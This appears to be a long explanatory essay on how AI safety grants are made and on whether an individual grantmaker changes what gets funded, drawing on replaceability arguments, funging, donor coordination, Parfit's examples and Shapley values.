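# Whether individual grantmakers change what gets funded in AI safety

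## How AI safety grants are decided, and why one grantmaker might not matter

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Philanthropists fund much of it, but they seldom pick the projects themselves. They rely on grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants, usually of someone else's money. The largest funder in the field is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its main adviser is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

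Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, expects a new AI grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from August 2026. That grantmaker could still have little counterfactual impact if someone else would have paid for the same projects. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person, decision or grant. Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done had they not taken the job.

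### From idea to payment

In passive grantmaking, the grantmaker judges proposals that applicants send in, often in reply to a published request. 80,000 Hours reports that a single request can bring in 500 proposals. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker identifies a gap, designs a project to fill it and finds people to run it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, is a current example.

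In practice the two styles overlap. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start one to teach practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, but according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and the grant that came with it persuaded it to go ahead. Without them, the institute might have started the fellowship a year or two later, or not at all.

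The grantmaker then investigates how much good the project would do if it went well, and whether these particular people are likely to make it go well. Applicants have a reason to oversell their plans, so the grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts. Grantmakers in AI safety rely mostly on rules of thumb, the results of similar grants and conversations with peers, rather than on formal calculation. They use rough arithmetic for sub-problems, such as estimating the chance that a bill gets through Congress.

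A funder makes a grant only if the proposal's expected value per dollar meets a minimum, called the bar. For its global health work, Coefficient Giving starts from the benefit of handing one dollar to a person with an annual income of $50,000, and every dollar it grants has to do over 2,000 times as much good as that. It does not use that number for AI safety, where two careful people can read the same proposal and disagree about whether it meets the bar.

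A grantmaker can also reshape the grant. She might pay for only part of the applicant's work, promise more money if the team reaches certain milestones, or offer to fund the same people for a different project. She then writes a recommendation for a senior colleague. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to the organisation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The process can be quick. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

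At other organisations the grantmaker has to persuade the funder directly. Funders tend to know less about the field than the staff do, and to give more weight to whether a grant excites them personally. They can also rule out whole categories of work, as Good Ventures did when it stopped funding some causes its adviser had supported. After making a grant, the grantmaker keeps in touch with the grantee, sometimes every other week and sometimes once a year.

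The investigator, the approver and the funder must all agree to a grant. The procedure therefore requires the investigator's agreement, but this doesn't show that the individual investigator changed what got funded, because the same procedure might well have led to the same grant with a different investigator.

### How much money there is, and whose

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety. Coefficient Giving alone reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025 total higher, at over $400 million, using a figure Coefficient Giving shared with it privately. Neither organisation explains the gap, but perhaps the two totals cover different programmes. Some of these commitments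 run over several years, so grantees will not spend $1 billion in 2026.

A few decisions account for a large part of the total, and three of them come to about $300 million. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

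Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of philanthropic AI safety funding through 2024, according to an estimate cited by 80,000 Hours. Other grantmakers include Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose best-known backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The *ai safety funder bulletin* also lists a fund, begun in 2017 under the Centre for Effective Altruism, that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, and warns that its payments may be late while it reorganises. Governments now fund AI safety too. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which had over £27 million for some 60 projects by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's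 total is roughly $35 million, about as much as Muehlhauser expects one new hire to direct in a year.

Much larger sums may be on the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that the same pledge was worth about $38 billion in February. The company has also promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, and the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The news site TechCrunch estimates the fund at about $80 billion, staff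 pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

None of this is AI safety money yet. The sums cover every cause from global health to animal welfare, and Anthropic's examples for its fund include direct payments to specific groups of people and help for workers displaced by AI. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, has estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies are public. But OpenAI has put off its listing until it can make confident claims about the safety of its models, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026). *AI safety's funding wave is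 waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) says the next wave of funding depends on two listings, only one of which has happened so far.

Funding for AI safety could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that much of Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is already tied to AI. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the field, which is hard to reconcile with the record so far. Figures in Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake at perhaps $500 million in late 2025, compared with about $21 billion in their foundation and his personal fortune. Dependence on Anthropic money is a more plausible concern for the next few years.

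### The sceptical argument

Against this background, the case that one grantmaker hardly matters rests on three premises.

1. Good projects are visible to several funders.
2. If one grantmaker misses a good project or turns it down, a colleague or another funder will pay for it.
3. If this person did not hold the job, someone about as good would.

The sceptic doesn't need all of these claims. If a project is visible and other funders are willing to pay for it, it will get funded even if nobody fills the grantmaker's position. If an equally good grantmaker would fill the position, that person would make the same grants even in a field with only one funder. Anyone who thinks grantmakers matter therefore has to rebut each argument separately.

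Some grants would surely have been made in some form whichever grantmaker handled them. Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $68 million for Epoch AI, which Coefficient Giving had already supported for four years. It is hard to believe that Coefficient Giving would have stopped funding Epoch if they had worked elsewhere. They may have changed the amount, which is more than double the total for those four years.

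The premises look weaker elsewhere. 80,000 Hours replies that philanthropy is not an efficient market and that many opportunities are hard to spot. It has a stake in the answer, since Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and used to employ the guide's author, and the guide exists to encourage people to become grantmakers. The reply is most convincing for active grantmaking, because other funders can't pick up a proposal that nobody has written.

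A second funder may also see a project without reviewing it carefully or funding it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks outside recommenders to judge its applicants. One of them, the blogger thezvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. He also saw more strong applications in 2025 than the fund could support. Delay matters too, because a founder who waits six months for another funder may have taken a job by then.

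80,000 Hours concedes part of a stronger version of the sceptic's case, under the name of adverse selection. When a grantmaker funds a project that no other funder will support, her counterfactual impact on whether it happens is as high as it can be. But the others may have had good reasons to decline, so the grants that most clearly depend on her could also be her worst. To have a large positive effect, she has to be right where several other informed people were wrong, or look for projects in places they did not.

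### There is no single understudy

When a grantmaker is absent, colleagues take over some of her projects, other funders pay for some, and a few wait for a later round. Her organisation may hire the runner-up for her job, or it may hire nobody, and grantmakers say that money then sits unspent for lack of staff. Estimating her effect therefore takes more than subtracting what one equally good stand-in would have achieved from what she achieved.

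Suppose a grantmaker recommends $30 million of grants in a year, and her position would otherwise have stayed empty. Without her, colleagues would have made $10 million of the same grants, another funder would have covered $5 million, and another $5 million would have arrived a year late. The projects that received the remaining $10 million would never have started. A rough estimate of her counterfactual impact is therefore $10 million of grants, plus another $5 million arriving a year earlier.

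That reading may give her too much credit. Her colleagues would presumably have funded the best projects first, so the third that disappeared would have been the weakest. The funder would also still have the unspent $10 million and might find a better use for it two years later.

It may equally be too harsh. Her colleagues would have had less time for their other work, and if they were already at capacity, each of her grants that they took on would have displaced one of their own. The other funder's $5 million would have come out of its budget for something else (the reverse of funging, where one funder's grant frees another's money for a different use). In the extreme case, with every colleague at capacity and every other budget fully spent, the field would give out $30 million less that year, even though half of her projects got their money on time. Checking only what happened to her projects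 would miss most of that loss.

So the lack of a single substitute doesn't by itself show how much a grantmaker matters. It makes her matter less where colleagues have spare time and other funders have spare money, and more where they have neither.

### The dollar, the decision, the person and the organisation

Muehlhauser's $30 million measures money moved. Whether a grantmaker matters depends on four further questions, which people often run together.

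How much an extra dollar matters depends on its marginal value, which is what it adds to the money already there, and on the grantee's room for more funding, which is how much more the grantee could spend well. For example, Redwood Research might spend its last $10 million on important experiments or on slightly better offices. The value of the dollar also depends on what the funder would otherwise have spent it on.

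When a project is far above the funding bar, the grant can be vital to the grantee, but the decision is close to automatic because any competent reviewer would approve it. Coefficient Giving has removed steps from its process especially for such grants. Judgement affects the outcome more near the bar, where approval and rejection are both defensible, but a project there is by definition only slightly better than the alternatives. A decision has large stakes mainly when a project's true value is far from its apparent value and someone can recognise the difference.

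Even an important grant decision may not depend on who made it, because colleagues who use the same criteria and sources and talk often will often reach the same conclusion. Individual grantmakers probably make the most difference when they find founders and design projects, since a replacement would have had different ideas and known different people. They may also make a difference by advising grantees or persuading them to ask for twice as much money.

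AI safety would have been a much smaller field in 2025 without Coefficient Giving, but each of its grant investigators could still be fairly easy to replace. A grantmaker can also be harder to replace than their employer, for example if they take a project to another funder after their employer rejects it or closes. For now, few other funders could give $160 million. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in July 2026 that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new money arrives. If he is right, the organisation will become easier to replace, but its grantmakers may not, because the new funders will need people who can do the same work.

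## Theory: what changes when a grantmaker takes or leaves the job

The question of who else would take the grantmaker's job comes from an older debate about choosing a career to do good. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) illustrates it with Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, someone slightly less efficient would take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie therefore saves one additional life a week.

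MacAskill was arguing for a different career, in which Sophie earns a high salary and donates most of it. Someone else would take the well-paid job if she didn't, but that person would probably donate very little, so nearly all of her donations are extra money for charity. A grantmaker is much more like the charity worker in this respect. She directs as much money as a very rich donor, but the money belongs to someone else, and the runner-up for her job would have the same budget to give away.

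Early advice from 80,000 Hours was blunter. *Just what is making a difference*, which the organisation now marks as out of date, said that most people would make "almost zero" difference in a competitive "ethical" career unless they had particularly special talents. *The replaceability effect* applied similar reasoning to investment banking, assuming that the best candidates differ only slightly and that the choice between them is close to random.

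*Everybody's replaceable*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the doubt to a job funding science. Its author imagines moving tens of millions of dollars to useful research, but notes that the US National Science Foundation and other large funders already have that goal. The author then suggests pandemic prevention as a more specific aim, but the US government already spends $1 billion a year on biosecurity. A grantmaker therefore has to consider other funders as well as the runner-up, who was Sophie's only concern, but the runner-up is enough to consider for now.

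### Second thoughts

80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retracted much of what people had taken from the organisation's early advice. The replaceability argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. The employer might fail to find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate might be much better than the next one, and the runner-up is free to do something useful elsewhere.

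80,000 Hours also apologised for sometimes presenting a "misleadingly simple view", which it worried had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including its own. It now suggested that candidates ask the employer what would happen if it couldn't hire them. That's sensible, though an employer trying to recruit someone has a reason to say they would be hard to replace.

MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex than in Sophie's case. When he estimates how much better it is to donate than to work for a charity, he assumes that half of the benefit from the charity job would happen anyway, compared with nine-tenths in Sophie's example. Sophie saves five lives a week under the first assumption and one under the second.

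### What taking the job is worth

A single sum can combine these considerations. Suppose a funder has offered a woman a grantmaking job, and the runner-up is a man.

- q is the chance that the seat would stay empty if she declined.
- G is the value of her work in the job.
- d is how much more her work is worth than the runner-up's would be.
- r is the value of what the runner-up does elsewhere if he doesn't get the job.
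- o is the value of what she would have done elsewhere.

If the job would otherwise go unfilled, the runner-up does the same thing whether or not she accepts, so what he does doesn't affect the comparison. By accepting, she adds G and gives up o, so the effect is G − o.

Suppose the runner-up would have taken the job if she had declined. He would have produced G − d in it, and she would have produced o elsewhere. If she accepts, she produces G in the job and he produces r elsewhere. The effect of her accepting is therefore (G + r) − (G − d + o), or d + r − o.

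Weighting the two cases by their chances gives:

**effect = qG + (1 − q)(d + r) − o**

The first row of the table uses G = 10, d = 1, r = 3 and o = 4, in illustrative units that don't stand for dollars, grants or lives. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers.

| | Seat always filled (q = 0) | Seat empty half the time (q = 0.5) | Seat always empty (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0 | 3 | 6 |
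| Runner-up does nothing useful elsewhere (r = 0) | −3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| She is far better than the runner-up (d = 5) | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With the original numbers, she should be indifferent between accepting and declining if the seat is sure to be filled, and each ten-point rise in the chance of an empty seat adds 0.6 to the net value of accepting. When the seat is always filled, the second row is Sophie's calculation with an alternative job added. She contributes 1 but gives up 4, so accepting does harm on balance. In the last column, d and r make no difference because the runner-up would not get the job even if she declined.

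G is the value of the grantmaker's work compared with leaving her position empty, so it excludes any grants that colleagues with spare time would have made anyway.

The alternative job should be discounted for replaceability too, because discounting only the grantmaking job biases the comparison against it. As 80,000 Hours pointed out about banking, a person who turns down one job and takes another still keeps somebody out of a job. Suppose her alternative is a research post that someone else would do almost as well. Her research might be worth 4, but the difference she would make by doing it might be only 1, so o should be 1. The effect of becoming a grantmaker then rises from 0 to 3, even with the seat always filled.

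### Will the seat stay empty?

Economists have a standard way to approach a version of this question. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many more jobs of a given type come into being when one more person joins the pool of workers for it. In the textbook model, an extra worker pushes pay down very slightly. Employers respond by creating some jobs, and some other workers respond by leaving for a different industry. The expected number of extra jobs is

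e_d / (e_s + e_d)

where e_d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay and e_s measures how strongly workers respond to it. If both respond equally, one more worker means half a job more.

The answer differs between industries. It is close to zero where a regulator caps the number of places, as with medical schools. It is probably below 0.5 for banking and consultancy, because people with those skills can easily work elsewhere. The article suggests perhaps 0.5 to 1 for charities, since people who want to work for a charity don't leave the sector over a small drop in pay.

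The model fits badly where the employer is looking for a rare kind of candidate. The article gives the example of GiveWell, which has said that it struggles to find people who match its very specific criteria. Anyone who joins such an employer increases its staff by close to one. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, calls this threshold hiring, where the employer takes everyone who meets its standard. He says the trading firm Jane Street hires this way, and concludes that joining it doesn't take a job from anyone else.

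Paul, a commenter on Kuhn's post, objected that something must determine the threshold. A firm that finds several good people this year may raise its standard next year and turn away someone it would previously have hired. Over several years, the effect of one more recruit would then look much more like the textbook answer. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, replying in the same thread, put the figure for ordinary job markets at 0.2 to 0.8.

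Paul's objection works well for an employer that has nearly as many staff as it can use. It is weaker for a funder whose money is growing faster than its staff, because one good hire will barely reduce the pressure to make the next. Hiring records could show whether AI safety funders do leave posts open.

The variable q can also stand for the share of time a seat would be empty. If a funder would need six months to find someone else for a two-year job, q is 0.25 and the effect with the original numbers is 1.5. This estimate is rough because it treats every month in the job as equally valuable.

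The effect of leaving a job is the same sum with its sign reversed, but the numbers will have changed since she accepted it. After two years she knows the grantees and works faster, so G is higher. The original runner-up has probably settled into other work, and the funder has to start a new search. So a grantmaker who was fairly easy to replace on her first day may be hard to replace by the time she considers quitting. But other employers will also value her experience, so o has probably risen too.

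### The gap the runner-up leaves behind

Real replacements mostly come from other jobs, but the example of Sophie doesn't account for the job her replacement leaves. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) called the comparison between a person and her direct replacement the "Simple Analysis". He criticised it because each replacement has to be replaced in turn, which he called the "Iteration Effect".

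Suppose the runner-up is a researcher at an AI safety organisation. If the woman declines the grantmaking job, he takes it, and his research post falls vacant. His employer might fill it with someone from a think tank, which then has a vacancy too. The chain stops when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone whose departure from their previous work is no loss to the field.

This means r is more complicated than the value of the runner-up's research. It is the difference he makes by staying where he is, and it has the same form as the first part of the original sum:

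r = q₂G₂ + (1 − q₂)(d₂ + r₂)

The subscript 2 marks the research post. G₂ is the value of his work there, q₂ is the chance that his employer couldn't replace him, d₂ is his advantage over his replacement, and r₂ is the difference the replacement makes in their current job. Suppose his research is worth 3. If nobody could replace him, r is 3, as in the original numbers. If his employer could easily hire someone from outside the field who would do the work almost as well, with d₂ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0, then r is 0.5. If the grantmaking seat is always filled, this change lowers the effect of her taking the job from 0 to −2.5.

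So a shortage of people matters even when the funder can fill the job within a week. When all the plausible candidates already work in AI safety, hiring one of them moves the vacancy to another post, and the field ends up a person short. A newcomer who takes the job prevents a vacancy somewhere along this chain of hires, though perhaps in a less important post than the one she took. 80,000 Hours judged that chain effects in banking were small because banking is so competitive. That reasoning works only if every post along the chain has plenty of able applicants.

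The chain can also quickly stop adding value. If the runner-up would be leaving an ordinary software job, AI safety loses nothing when he leaves it, and her refusal brings a new person into the field, which favours refusing. A runner-up who is turned down may spend months looking for work, or end up in a job that does little good by the values of whoever is making the estimate. If she cares mainly about AI safety and he would go on to work on global health, she may put a low value on r even though his work is excellent.

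Being the best candidate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for taking the job to be the better choice. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* notes that taking a job can be worthwhile even with no advantage over the replacement, because it frees that person for something else. For example, if d = 0, r = 5, o = 4 and the seat is always filled, the effect is +1. But a brilliant researcher who would also make the best grantmaker may do more good by staying in research and letting a slightly worse grantmaker have the job.

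### How good is the runner-up?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a simple spreadsheet model to test whether the second-best applicant in a large pool, say 500 people, must be nearly as good as the best. The model drew imaginary applicants at random and compared the top two in pools of different sizes.

The result depended on how ability is spread. On a normal curve, like the one for height, most people are close to the average and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. The gap between the top two applicants shrank quickly as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the best applicant was only a modest setback. A log-normal curve looks more like the one for income, with most people bunched at the low end and a few far above them. On the log-normal curve that 80,000 Hours used, the gap grew with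 the pool. A bigger pool contains more people who might be nearly as good as the best applicant, but it is also more likely to contain someone exceptional, and the second effect was stronger.

This does not require an extreme spread. The gap stayed constant when sigma, which sets the width of a log-normal curve, was 0.4. At that width, someone better than 84% of applicants would do about 1.5 times as much as the median applicant. The gap grows when the spread is wider.

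In a larger pool, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up is larger as an amount but smaller as a proportion of the best applicant's output. On a wide curve with a sigma of 1, the best applicant in a pool of 10 typically beats the runner-up by about twice the median applicant's output, and in a pool of 1,000 by six to seven times. But the runner-up typically does about 60% as much as the winner in the small pool and about 75% as much in the large one. More work is therefore lost without the winner in the large pool, though a sceptic could fairly say that three-quarters of the winner's work would get done anyway. The amount matters more for deciding whether to take the job, because d in the formula is an amount.

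80,000 Hours was very unsure which curve describes real jobs. It had seen some evidence that output follows a normal curve even in complex work such as medicine, but it suspected that output varies much more widely in the most difficult and creative work, such as research. Grantmaking probably includes both kinds of work, with grantmakers differing little in how well they judge clear-cut applications and much more in how well they find founders.

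Even if ability varies widely across the population, it may vary much less among applicants, because people who would be terrible at the job rarely apply, and neither do people with better options. Hiring is also error-prone. Luck in interviews helps decide who ranks first, so the top applicant's true lead is usually smaller than it appears. When 80,000 Hours added such errors to the model, the gaps shrank. The errors are probably large for grantmakers, because grants take years to show results and nobody can check an applicant's judgement against them in time. Sometimes the runner-up would have been better, which makes d negative.

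The number of openings matters too. One organisation told 80,000 Hours that its best applicants were hard to tell apart, but it was trying to hire ten people at once. In the log-normal model, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. An organisation that grows faster than its pool of applicants also faces these smaller gaps over time, as it hires people further down the list.

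Some of the ten hires are still harder to replace than others. If any one of them declines, the organisation offers the job to the eleventh applicant, who is almost as good as the tenth but may be far worse than the first. An applicant seldom knows where she ranked, so in a large round she should perhaps assume that her advantage over the replacement is small and allow some chance that it is very large.

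A large pool therefore implies a close substitute when many applicants could do the job and differ only modestly, or when the funder is hiring so many people that the offer is marginal. The number of applications doesn't show whether either condition holds. Only two of 500 applicants might meet the funder's standard, and the best person for the job might not have applied, since 80,000 Hours has often found that the strongest candidates need a lot of encouragement to apply.

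If only one applicant meets the funder's standard and she declines, the funder may hire nobody. 80,000 Hours reports that organisations sometimes do this after losing their first choice. So d and q are connected. Suppose her work is worth 10 and the funder won't hire anyone whose work would be worth less than 7. Then d is at most 3 when the runner-up gets the job, because the funder would leave the job unfilled rather than hire someone worse. Comparing only pairs of people whom a funder was willing to hire therefore makes grantmakers seem more replaceable than they are.

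Who gets the job can also greatly change what gets funded even when d is small. For example, she might fund three teams working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, while he might fund three policy groups he knows from a previous job. If the two sets of grants are equally valuable, d is zero, but which three teams get funded still depends on who got the job.

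## Theory: what changes when several funders could pay for the same project

Suppose now that nobody would replace the grantmaker, but a second funder likes the same project, which is worth 100 in the same illustrative units as before. The two funders share the cost, though either would have paid all of it alone. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the project would have gone ahead without its money. But if both had refused, there would be no project, so together they made a difference of 100. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because it has more causes than were necessary to produce it.

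In the reverse case, neither funder can afford the project alone, so it goes ahead only if both pay. If either refused, the project's whole value of 100 would be lost. Each funder therefore has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the two impacts add up to 200, twice the project's value.

Both results are arithmetically correct, because the counterfactual impacts of different parties don't have to add up to the total. People go wrong when they add them up anyway, or when a funder in the first case concludes from its impact of zero that its choice didn't matter.

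### Parfit's rescuers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit devotes a chapter to mistakes of this kind, beginning with the idea that each person should count a share of the total benefit. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that would save them. Five people are willing to go, but one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten, so on the share view the fifth person should go too. The ten others would then die, even though four people were enough to save the miners.

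The share view can also lead people to abandon a rescue that needs them. If there are only four rescuers and the lift needs all of them, each one's share is 25 lives. A rescuer who followed the share view and could save 50 people elsewhere would leave, and the 100 miners would die. Parfit's own rule is to choose the act after which people are better off overall, however many others helped to cause the benefit. He also imagines someone who can save either J's life or K's arm. If this person knows that someone else will certainly save J if he doesn't, and that nobody else can save K's arm, he should save the arm. By the same reasoning, a modest project that nobody else will support may deserve a grantmaker's time more than an excellent one that already has a backer.

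So "I would make no difference" is often a good reason to fund something else. But Parfit also describes a murder in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither of them changed the outcome, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A funder who backs a harmful project is therefore not excused by the fact that another funder backed it too.

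Parfit extends this principle to benefits, within limits. In one of his cases, a thousand altruists each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. They have a reason to do so because they have good grounds to believe that every pint will help. Another altruist arrives when the cart is already full, and she has no reason to add her pint because it would only make a pint overflow. A funder with no idea whether anyone else will pay is like the first thousand, and has a reason to approve a grant even if it later turns out that someone else would have paid. A funder that knows the project already has all the money it can use should look for something else to fund.

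Most grantmakers are somewhere in between, and think another funder will probably pay but might not. When an effect is uncertain, Parfit advises multiplying the size of the benefit by the chance of producing it. He applies this even to voting in a US presidential election, where he cites estimates that one voter has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding the result.

### What happens to the other funder's money

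In the opening example, the money the second funder could have saved would have done no good elsewhere. Usually it would pay for something else, an effect called funging.

Let v be the value of the project, p the chance that another funder would have paid for it, and m the value of what that funder does with the money it saves. If the other funder would have paid, the project happens either way and the grant adds only m. If not, the grant adds the whole project. The expected effect is therefore:

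**effect = pm + (1 − p)v**

With v = 100, p = 0.7 and m = 40, the effect is 28 + 30 = 58. If m is 5, the effect falls to 33.5.

The value of m is low when money is plentiful. A funder that is short of money can spend a saved million on the best of the good projects it had to turn down. A funder that has already paid for everything above its bar can only spend the million on something below the bar, or keep it. Money it keeps still has value because it can pay for a grant in a later year. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later (2016 Update)* also describes a benchmark of recommending a gift only if it seemed better than giving cash directly to the poorest people the funder could reach. A funder willing to fall back on cash transfers has a rough minimum for m. Money set aside for AI safety may have no comparable fallback.

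The grantmaker's own employer could also have spent its money on something else. If its next best use is also worth m, the gain from making the grant is pm + (1 − p)v − m, or (1 − p)(v − m). This is 18 when m is 40 and 28.5 when m is 5. When money is plentiful, m is low, so the grant has a smaller effect but a larger gain over the employer's next best use. The gain is the better measure of a grantmaker's contribution, because her employer has the money with or without her. Funging alone is therefore no reason to reject a project that beats both funders' alternatives, as long as there is some chance that nobody else would pay.

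The other funder may save staff time as well as money. Suppose its staff would have needed a month to investigate the project. If they hear about the grant before they start, they can spend that month on another proposal. If the funder has more money than its staff have time to grant, the extra month might lead to a grant worth 60 that it would not otherwise have made. Then m is 60 and the effect of the original grant is 72, even though money is plentiful. If the other funder hears only after it has finished investigating, the grant saves it only money. Grantmakers can therefore make their grants more valuable by telling each other early what they plan to fund.

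A grant can also attract another funder's money. In *Shapley values*, the researcher Nuño Sempere (2019) gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bednets, leading the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. If the Gates Foundation would otherwise have spent the $400,000 on something half as valuable, the effect of the first commitment is worth $1.2 million of bednets. It would be worth less than $1 million if the Gates Foundation had given up something better than bednets.

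### Waiting for the other donor

Two funders may each think their own second choice is much better than the other's. Suppose each believes that its own money would do 40 units of good elsewhere and that the other's would do only 5. If the project is worth v = 100 and each funder thinks the other would pay for it with probability p = 0.7, a funder that pays expects to add 33.5 but gives up 40, so each would rather wait for the other. If both wait, the project gets nothing, and each was wrong to think the other had a 70% chance of paying.

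The charity evaluator GiveWell described a version of this problem in *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014). In its example, Alice and Bob are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they have a reason to support something else instead. So neither has a reason to be open about their plans, and both have a reason to delay. GiveWell's ideal was for them to be honest with each other and pay half each.

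GiveWell faced this problem in practice because it advised Good Ventures, which was giving slightly more to GiveWell's recommended charities than GiveWell expected all individual donors combined to give. Good Ventures could have waited until year-end and topped up each charity to its exact target. But then someone who gave $1,000 to one charity would only have moved $1,000 of Good Ventures' money to the others. GiveWell and Good Ventures therefore agreed to fix and announce the grants before most people donated.

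In a harder case, a donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI could use at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift towards its own target, SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million, the same as without the donor. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, SCI would have had $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between these two outcomes, at $6.8 million, so half of the donor's gift was extra money for SCI and the other half replaced money it would have received anyway (funging).

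Splitting a funding gap works less well over several years. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out that when an unfilled gap carries over, a small donor's gift this year may reduce what the large donor has to pay next year. GiveWell had acknowledged this link but considered it very indirect, because charities' situations change so much from year to year. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman objects to treating other donors as opponents when they haven't started to hold back funding.

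Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on GiveWell's post, suggested that if Alice and Bob trust each other, one of them could fill the whole gap while the other supports the next best charity, which they would choose together. This seems a better model for AI safety grantmakers with similar goals, who can avoid duplicating paperwork and pool their knowledge to choose the second project. It won't solve the problem when they strongly disagree about which project should come second.

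### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide a joint result among the parties that produced it. If the parties join one at a time, each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order. Two funders, A and B, can join in only two orders.

| | Either funder can pay alone | Project needs both |
|---|---|---|
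| A joins first | A adds 100 | A adds 0 |
| A joins second | A adds 0 | A adds 100 |
| A's Shapley value | 50 | 50 |
| A's counterfactual impact | 0 | 100 |

B's figures are the same, so in both cases the Shapley values add up to 100.

Sempere argues that the Shapley value is a better measure than counterfactual impact. Shapley values always add up to the total impact, parties with identical roles get identical credit, and a party that never adds anything gets none. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, although each has a counterfactual impact of zero if the other would have invented it anyway. Credit also doesn't depend on the order in which people act, so a donor can't claim all of it by waiting for others to pay first and then completing the project.

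Sempere also argues that donors who maximise their Shapley values will produce better results. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project worth 15, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 in the joint project, since it would fail without either of them, but 10 in a separate one. So if they both maximise counterfactual impact, he says, they will choose the joint project and produce a total of 15 instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the joint project and 10 each in the separate ones, so if they maximised those, they would fund the separate projects.

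The example is less damaging to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. Alice's impact in the joint project is 15 only if Bob also funds it. If he has already paid, she should complete the project, because her separate project would add only 10 and his $1,000 would achieve nothing. If she compared 7.5 with 10, she would make the wrong choice. If neither has paid yet, they can talk and compare a total of 15 with a total of 20. Parfit allows for this case. He says that someone who made the best choice given what others did may still have failed to do what she should if she could have persuaded the group to do something better.

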